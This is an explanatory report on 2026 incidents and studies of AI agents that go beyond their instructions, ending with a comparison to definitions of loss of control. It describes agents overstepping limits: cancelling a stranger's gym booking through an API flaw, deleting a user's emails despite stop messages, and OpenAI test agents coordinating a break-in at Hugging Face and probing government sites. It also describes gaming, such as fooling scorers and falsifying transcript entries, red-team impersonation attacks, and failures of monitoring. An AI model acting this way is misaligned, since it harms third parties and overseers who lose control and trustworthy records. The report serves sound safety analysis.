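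Suspicion of AI-written comments also causes harm. Readers commenting on Shambaugh's posts accused one commenter of being a bot. They told another, whose comment openly came from an OpenClaw agent, that nobody was reading it. A reply under the first commenter's name objected that there was no proof and called the accusation defamation. Another reader then said that reply was AI-generated too.

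## Personal agents that went beyond their instructions

MJ Rathbun's personality file included an instruction not to stand down, which partly explains its article about Shambaugh. Other agents have gone beyond their instructions while doing ordinary chores, with no attacker involved and nothing provocative in those instructions. The two best-known cases of 2026 involved a gym class and an overfull inbox.

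### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda, asked an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book places in gym classes that filled up quickly. ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August 2026 and described it as the country's first known autonomous cyber attack, a description other outlets repeated.

The events were months old by then. Bird wrote about the flaw in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* in April, the week Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* also gives an April date. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, places the incident a week before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. This is probably a mistake, because that disclosure came in the summer.

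The gym's website passes bookings to its software through an API, an interface that other programs can also use. Members using the website can choose only from the options it shows, but an agent can send its own requests to the API. Bird's agent found that the API accepted bookings far beyond the normal window, by weeks in some accounts and months in others.

Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC's account, in which Bird asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent replied that the API didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test was a real cancellation that removed a stranger from the list and moved Bird up to third.

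Bird told the agent to reverse the change, but it replied that it couldn't add the person back. Men's Fitness reports that the software checked permissions when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled. That is probably why the agent could remove the stranger but not restore them. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue.

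Bird then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, and approved the email before it went out. The company told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun", that any similar agent software could have done the same, and that the newest models from the leading companies would usually refuse.

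### How far to believe the gym story

The story depends heavily on Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products. Information Age reported that the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion dismissed his account for that reason. His own post, which he has since deleted, says the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations but doesn't mention that it had cancelled one. This omission isn't strong evidence against the later version, though, because Bird was writing on his employer's website and had good reason to leave that out. The ABC also published messages between Bird and the agent, but outsiders cannot check them against the gym's records.

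The security company Aikido tested whether an agent would behave this way, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). Aikido built a mock booking system with the two reported flaws, connected it to an April version of OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, and held ten conversations with the agent. Without being told to exploit a flaw, the agent booked beyond the one-week limit in nine conversations, five times after only the first message, and cancelled another fictional user's reservation in two.

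The nine bookings are less alarming than they sound, because only the website enforced the limit and an agent that sent its requests straight to the API could exceed it without being blocked. Cancelling somebody else's place is harder to excuse, but it happened in two cases out of ten, a sample so small that the true rate for that setup could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Aikido also left the model's extended reasoning switched off, and expected more refusals with it on.

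The test makes Bird's account believable but does not confirm it. It also fits a warning Anthropic published when it released Opus 4.6 in February, that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky steps without asking permission.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February, she connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox after trying it for weeks on a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

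Willison reproduced Yue's screenshots, which show her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked it to describe what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue eventually ran to the Mac mini computer where the agent was working.

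Yue blamed compaction, a step in which OpenClaw summarises long conversations. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. This is plausible because it would explain why the same instruction had worked on the small inbox. But nobody has published the summary, and CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, points out that the public material doesn't independently confirm the cause.

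Yue was less certain about why the agent acted as it did than many retellings suggest. When someone on X suggested that another instruction had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

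Her explanation also seems incomplete, because if the summary had dropped only the words about waiting, the agent would still have had a request for suggestions. It probably started deleting because the summary turned that request into something like "clear out old email", or because a leftover line encouraged it to act.

Compaction also doesn't easily explain why Yue's stop messages failed, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The messages may have waited in a queue until the current job ended, or the model may have received them in time and continued anyway. A log of when each message reached the model would show which happened. In either case, she needed a stop control that halts the program without relying on the model.

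### Two weeks of tests in *Agents of Chaos*

Bird and Yue were using their agents for real errands and kept no research records. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up OpenClaw agents in a laboratory and documented what happened when other people dealt with them. Of the six agents they named, four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, memory files and isolated virtual machines, and talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

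Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The study describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which the agents withstood an attempt. Most of the cases involved someone deliberately misleading the agent, so they are better evidence of what an agent will do for a stranger than of how it handles ordinary chores.

A researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and proposed resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. It reset the account after the researcher had approved twice. This wiped Ash's email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The email with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, although Ash had reported deleting it.

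Ash asked for approval before taking the drastic step, but it asked someone other than its owner. An approval rule protects an owner only if the software can identify the owner correctly.

Agents also failed with little trickery. One researcher got a list of 124 emails from Ash, most of them unrelated to the researcher, by claiming to be in a hurry. When another researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, they kept talking for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small, but nobody had given them a reason to stop. Another agent's replies about Hong Kong politics broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers blamed on the Chinese company that provided the model. Changing the agent's permissions would do little to fix that.

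The agents often handled one version of a problem well and failed at another.

| Problem | What an agent got right | What an agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Refused to give out a Social Security number | Sent the whole email that contained it |
| Someone posing as the owner | Noticed a changed display name in the same channel | Accepted the name in a new private channel and deleted its memory files |
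| Open-ended jobs | Stopped checking for file changes once there were none | Started two background programs that had no end point |
| Planted instructions | Refused hidden messages and over 14 kinds of fake system command | Followed rules in an online document that an outsider could edit |
| Pressure through guilt | Refused to erase its entire memory | Removed people's names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server |

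Other attempts also failed. Agents declined to help forge an email and kept to the permitted way of changing data. In another case, an agent recognised that a researcher was manipulating its partner, and the two agents worked out a shared safety policy without being told to. Still, a refusal is weak evidence that an agent will resist later attempts. Several researchers had failed to pass as Ash's owner before one of them succeeded through a new channel.

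Shapira and colleagues also found that, in contrast to stories about runaway agents, their agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them keep working alone. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Faults in an early version of OpenClaw may have contributed, but the pattern continued after the team fixed its setup. The researchers concluded that the agents could complete parts of a task but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision back to a person. An agent with this limitation can be passive for days and still take drastic action while carrying out a task.

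### Four explanations

Four explanations for such behaviour are common: the request was vague, the agent lost an instruction from its memory, it had more permissions than it needed, or the model treated an obstacle as a problem to solve. All four can apply to the same incident. A good way to tell them apart is to repeat the task many times in a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
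|---|---|---|
| Vague request | State the limits plainly | The agent stops overstepping |
| Lost instruction | Give the same instruction in short and long conversations | The agent oversteps only after compaction |
| Excessive permissions | Remove access that the task doesn't need | The agent may still try, but the harm stops |
| Obstacles treated as problems | Add or remove an obstacle, and try other models | The agent oversteps mainly when blocked, and some models do so more than others |

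Logs are better evidence than the agent's own explanation. When a model is asked why it did something, it produces new text, which may be wrong, as Ash's report about the deleted secret was. The useful logs record the exact text the model received before it acted, any reasoning it wrote at that point, and the commands it then issued.

**The gym.** Bird worded his request loosely. He asked whether a move was possible, and the agent made one to find out. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the agent to move him, which makes the request sound more like an order than it was. Either way, most people would assume that an assistant shouldn't remove a stranger from the list. In eight of Aikido's ten runs, the agent cancelled nobody's reservation, so a loosely worded request doesn't always lead to a cancellation.

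Nothing in the reports suggests that the agent lost an instruction, and excessive permissions only partly explain what happened. Bird had let the agent make live bookings without asking him first, but the gym's faulty software allowed it to cancel other people's places. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the "real risk" was this kind of fragile infrastructure. She also called the case a "textbook alignment failure". Both descriptions can be right, since the flaw made the cancellation possible but the agent still had to attempt it.

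The model probably made the attempt because it treated the waiting list as a problem to solve. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), calls this specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Schneier compares the agent to a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way. If Steinberger is right about newer models, they should cancel fewer reservations in Aikido's imitation gym, which would be easy to check.

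The agent most likely began deleting Yue's emails because compaction had removed her instruction, which was too clear for vagueness to be a good explanation. This is still unconfirmed. Yue could have tested it by putting the instruction in one of the files that OpenClaw adds to the model's text on every turn, where compaction would not remove it, and running the agent on a copy of the large inbox. The mistake did damage because the agent had permission to delete emails. It didn't need that permission, since she had asked only for suggestions.

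A program written to clear an inbox would normally loop, however the model interpreted Yue's messages, so the note about looping "until we clear everything old" does not by itself show that the model was persisting despite obstacles. The case would be much more serious if a log showed that the model had read "STOP OPENCLAW" and then issued another deletion.

A less well-documented incident involved Chris Boyd, who lives in North Carolina and had been using OpenClaw without trouble to send a news summary to his inbox every morning. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other contacts, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*. The article doesn't establish what triggered the messages, but the main issue is that the agent had access to his contacts, which it didn't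 need to deliver a news summary.

The explanations suggest different remedies: a better-worded request in the gym case and a better memory for the agent in Yue's. ASD recommends keeping agents to low-risk tasks and having a person approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. Approval before each cancellation or deletion would probably have prevented the harm in both cases, if the software had enforced it and Bird and Yue had read what they were approving.

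### What anecdotes can't show about frequency

These incidents don't show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. If 100,000 agents each carried out ten tasks a day and one task in a million went badly wrong, the failures could supply a new story about once a day, although any one owner could expect to wait centuries for an incident. The same number of stories could also come from a much higher failure rate if most owners never reported incidents.

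Publicity also affects which incidents become known. Fortune (2026) wrote that Yue became the most talked about person at Meta for a day. Her job was a large part of the reason, and an accountant who lost 200 emails would probably have attracted little notice. People also tend to notice damage to their own inboxes, while a gym member who drops off a waiting list may blame a glitch. Harm to third parties is therefore probably missing from the public record more often than harm to owners.

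Neither study shows how often personal agents fail in ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and people were trying to break their agents. Aikido counted both successes and failures, but only for one version of OpenClaw, one model and one fictional gym. A useful estimate would need logs from a random sample of ordinary users, including days when nothing went wrong, and a way to ask the people the agents dealt with whether they had been affected.

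## OpenAI's agents on the open internet and the Hugging Face break-in

Bird and Yue each ran one agent, while OpenAI started tens of thousands at once in July 2026. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other OpenAI agents had already traded test answers on an abandoned website and tried to hack public data services, including government ones.

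OpenAI was training or testing these agents, and no customer was using them. About 95 per cent of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but some of its safeguards were switched off for the test.

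The case still belongs with OpenClaw and Moltbook because the agents acted on other people's live systems. Hugging Face and the government agencies were third parties, as were Scott Shambaugh and the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

### What happened, and when the public learned of it

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

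In early September, Reuters reported an earlier incident in which thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, found more such sites within hours by having his own agent search for similar traces. OpenAI has since confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

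On 23 September Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI oversight, published evidence of AI agent activity going back to March. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a web-security service.

| When it happened (2026) | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 March | Agents went to unusual lengths to collect public data | 23 September |
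| 5 May–18 June | Hack of RubyGems | Before 23 September |
| 24 May–22 June | Agents traded answers on the wiki | Early September |
| 25 May–21 June | Hacking attempts on public data services in three countries | 23–30 September |
| 8–13 July | Agents organised and carried out the Hugging Face break-in | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| 13–19 July | Agents took over a group of OpenAI's own research computers | August |
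| 20 September | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | By 27 September |

RubyGems distributes add-on packages for the programming language Ruby. Cable and colleagues list the RubyGems incident with the wiki and Hugging Face cases. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, they were attacking an outside service three days before the first attempt to reach the internet that OpenAI described in its August report.

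The evidence for March is stronger than for anything earlier. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another as each failed, and thousands of requests from mid-April followed the same pattern. These later requests had many of the same targets as the wiki agents and dropped sharply on the same day as activity on the wiki. Cable and colleagues also found bursts of searches for Thai government data and theme-park statistics from November 2025, but these were simpler and could have come from somebody else's software.

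### How 700 agents joined an attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

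The 1,200 agents that found the message board were at most about 6 per cent of those OpenAI had started, since "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But of 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 per cent joined in, most of them quickly.

Agents divided up the work. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others, occasionally under pressure.

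The agents often coordinated poorly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, including credentials for the company's messaging system. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also altered a private code repository, but none of that code went into use.

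The attack was easy to notice. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions and queries, and ThePrint's *OpenAI's rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) called the agents "downright loud". This is only weakly reassuring, because OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had mostly died down by then because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but could not identify it. It is therefore unknown how far the agents would have got against Hugging Face's defences alone.

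The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people on four other services. They stored data in one, sent traffic through another and only read from the remaining two, according to a July update by OpenAI (2026). They took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, though Modal's own platform remained secure. Agents, some of them running on a different unreleased model, also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers on 19 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

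### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers, and in August it still called looking up solutions "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the most common motive was to learn how the test was scored.

Their explanation fits the events better, because most of the agents could already produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They had worked out how within hours of setting up the message board. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face for records of earlier test runs that might show how to fool such a scorer.

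OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag. "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score," OpenAI wrote. Its August account includes these facts, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. But the disagreement matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers wouldn't have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

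Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But hard tasks keep agents working longer, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from the tasks being impossible and how much from the longer runs.

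Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined anyway to help their "peers". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another agent hesitated until a different one posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Ash, the laboratory agent that reset its owner's email account, made a similar mistake by accepting approval from someone with no authority to give it.

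Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. But Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so either the monitors use a different record or OpenAI's statement is too strong.

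### The limits OpenAI set on the inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that this period began on 7 July, the date from which nearly all the data the three reviewed begins.

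These terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's research computers, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for improvement. They also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Four weeks after the inquiry's report appeared, Transluce published evidence that it was.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. In a footnote, they say they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

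OpenAI shared data generously within those limits. It gave the team transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and twice invited them back to fill gaps. The final collection covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the main week.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They could not question the other model. Sol made mistakes that the team was slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The numbers of messages and participants come from large datasets that the team could check in several ways. The account of motives is less certain because it depends more on excerpts that Sol selected, although it has independent support: the agents already had the flags.

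### Hacking attempts during ordinary searches

Transluce's evidence from public websites suggests that attacks like the one on Hugging Face aren't limited to tests such as ExploitGym, in which agents are told to hack something. In the first three attempts that Cable and colleagues reported, the agents were looking up ordinary facts and turned to hacking after other methods had failed.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more cases. The attempts were crude, and the researchers are more confident in attributing some of them to OpenAI's agents than others.

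| Target | Date | Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link to the wiki agents |
| Data USA, a free collection of US government data | 28 May | Direct link, from shared targets, methods and timing |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar behaviour, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Labels in the requests, and OpenAI's own disclosure |
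| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Direct link, and OpenAI acknowledged a role in Australia |

The task is clearest in the Education Department case. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of search problems, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those fitted that question. Anyone could add such a label, so by itself it would be weak evidence that the requests came from OpenAI. But *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the department was among the agencies whose sites OpenAI's agents had targeted during testing.

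The agents sent the department more than 200,000 requests that day, an average of more than two a second. The department reported no effect on its services. In Canada, 13 of 899 requests were hacking attempts, and the rest were searches for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

Transluce could see what the agents requested but not their instructions or reasoning, so the conclusion that their tasks were ordinary searches is an inference. The inference is strong where the requests match a published question, and the 899 requests about Edwardian divorces would be hard to explain as a hacking exercise.

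The researchers also found agents using aggressive methods, short of hacking, on sites run by the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and several states. Some of this broke the sites' usage rules. The researchers found no case in these datasets of an agent accessing non-public information.

Some news reports went further than the evidence. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) connected the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas Transluce had connected them to the agents on the wiki. *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) applied Transluce's doubts about attribution to both the US and Canadian cases, but Transluce had expressed them only about the Canadian one.

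### Australia's account of a successful intrusion

Transluce found no successful intrusion in any of the five cases. But on the day its first report appeared, the Australian government announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nolan reported that the agents had reached non-public information and gained write access to file servers. In *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, Kovacs (2026) also described the access as unauthorised and the information as non-public.

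The two findings are compatible. Transluce saw only the requests that passed through public services, and it warned that agents could have succeeded by other routes. A government can examine its own servers, so its statement is better evidence of what happened there. Cable and colleagues think the events the government described probably overlap with the attempts they found on 20 and 21 June.

Non-public information could mean anything from draft statistics to patients' records, since the agency holds much besides Medicare data. Nolan's report doesn't establish that the agents read anyone's medical claims. Their ability to write to the servers may have been the more serious problem, since it may have let them change or destroy stored data.

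OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion on 10 September, about eleven weeks after the attempts Transluce dated. In late July, OpenAI had said that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may have been consistent with what it knew then, but OpenAI had evidently either missed the intrusion at a government agency or not yet reached it in its review.

Officials in the United States and Canada reported no sign of a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny, so the word "infiltrated" in Moon's headline isn't well supported. OpenAI said only that its agents had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet in training and testing.

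### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's August report shows that its staff had several chances to intervene before July. Axios made this the main point of its coverage in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get internet access and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note asking whether anyone had it, and other agents soon began leaving notes too. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

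On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service and shut it down. OpenAI's security team then found that the agents had gained administrator access to the service. The team repaired it and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance.

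OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alarm about its own systems. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down the models involved, but six days later it found another version still running.

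### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI blames four habits: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seems impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. It found that training had rewarded some of these habits. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch and shared data they weren't supposed to share.

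This fits Cable and colleagues' suggestion that the agents may have learned to get around obstacles over several training runs, moving from simple searches in November to hacking attempts in May. Neither Transluce's account nor OpenAI's proves this, because Transluce can't identify which models sent the requests and OpenAI's published figures on these habits cover a single training run.

OpenAI has tightened isolation and now uses software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It is training models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

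According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor was run on past events after being improved with knowledge of what to look for, so the claim probably overstates how well it would handle something new. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff had decided not to act. The more useful change may be a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

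OpenAI also reports that its models can become over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring for customers, but the experiments were preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave roughly seven attackers where there would have been 700.

An incident on 20 September tested these remedies. An agent in training, which should have been searching a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes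 AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Transluce had also found signs of similar activity, including failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, until at least 16 September and possibly until the 20th. It is less clear whether those agents belonged to OpenAI. If they did, they were still active about a month after the company announced stricter controls on 18 August.

Other developers' models have behaved in similar ways. On 28 July AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model,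 those totals don't show which was more prone to such actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

On 23 October OpenAI went further and said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). If the new barriers hold, this will protect outsiders from agents in training. It won't by itself remove habits that models have already learned, and agents released to customers will still interact with other people's live websites.

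## How these cases compare with loss of control

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without anyone directing them. Some definitions of loss of control would cover this attack, but the best-known one probably would not.

### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control narrowly. At least one general-purpose AI system must be running "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

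A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had required only that people have "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording excludes cases in which people have no clear path for a day and then find an easy fix. It adds cases in which people know how to regain control but could do so only by causing extreme disruption, for example by shutting down much of the internet.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition because it limits "loss of control" to catastrophic or existential risks. The definition gives no figure for "extremely costly". People can still plan a recovery when regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, the new situation lasts indefinitely, though it may not end in extinction.

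Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A United Nations panel uses similar words. Neither definition mentions how hard it is to regain control, so the minutes in which Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent from deleting emails might count as a very small loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, usable definition in AI research or other safety-critical industries.

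The 2026 report lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the access and opportunity to do so.

The first condition requires a system to combine several abilities, including hiding from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. The harmful tendency could come from misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, or from a person who instructs the system to escape control. The danger of an environment depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do.

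The report covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It leaves out the passive kind, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

In February the report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Part of its reasoning is now out of date. It said that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, and its chart of the skills needed for self-replication covered the old models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. By July, OpenAI's agents were passing unfinished work to one another for days. There is still much less evidence that agents can resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

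### The cases side by side

| Case | Who set the goal? | Was the harmful step requested? | Did the agent persist when blocked? | How quickly could people stop it? | Was the harm reversible? | Would a more capable model make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook database | No agent was pursuing one | No, the site lacked access rules | Not applicable | Within hours of the first reports | Partly: Moltbook replaced its tokens, but copied messages stay copied | Mixed: it might write safer code, but a hijacked agent could do more |
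| Malicious OpenClaw skills | The attacker | Yes, by the attacker | Not reported | Once the owner noticed and removed the skill | Partly: keys are replaceable, stolen data is not | Mixed: it might spot the trap or carry out the theft better |
| Article about Scott Shambaugh | The operator set the coding work, and the agent probably chose the attack | Probably not | Yes, after he declined its code | At once, but the operator waited six days | Partly: deleting the article wouldn't undo its effect on readers | Probably, by making the article more convincing |
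| Jack Luo's MoltMatch profile | Luo, in broad terms | No | Not reported | At once, when he noticed | Mostly | Probably not |
| Gym waiting list | Andrew Bird | No, he asked whether it was possible | It bypassed the website's booking limit | Only by requiring approval beforehand | Not by the agent | Mixed: it might find more flaws but refuse more often |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Yue | No, she had forbidden it | It continued despite stop messages, which may not have reached the model | Within minutes, at the computer | Not established | Mixed: it might follow instructions better but delete faster |
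| Hugging Face | OpenAI set the test, and the agents chose the target | No, the test covered other software | Yes | Within days | Partly: passwords are replaceable, but copied data is not | Yes, if its safeguards didn't improve too |

The database and the malicious skills have little to do with an agent's tendencies. A developer left out a database setting, and a criminal wrote the harmful instructions in the skills. A much less capable agent would have been exposed to the same danger. These cases show how readily people create the conditions that loss of control would require.

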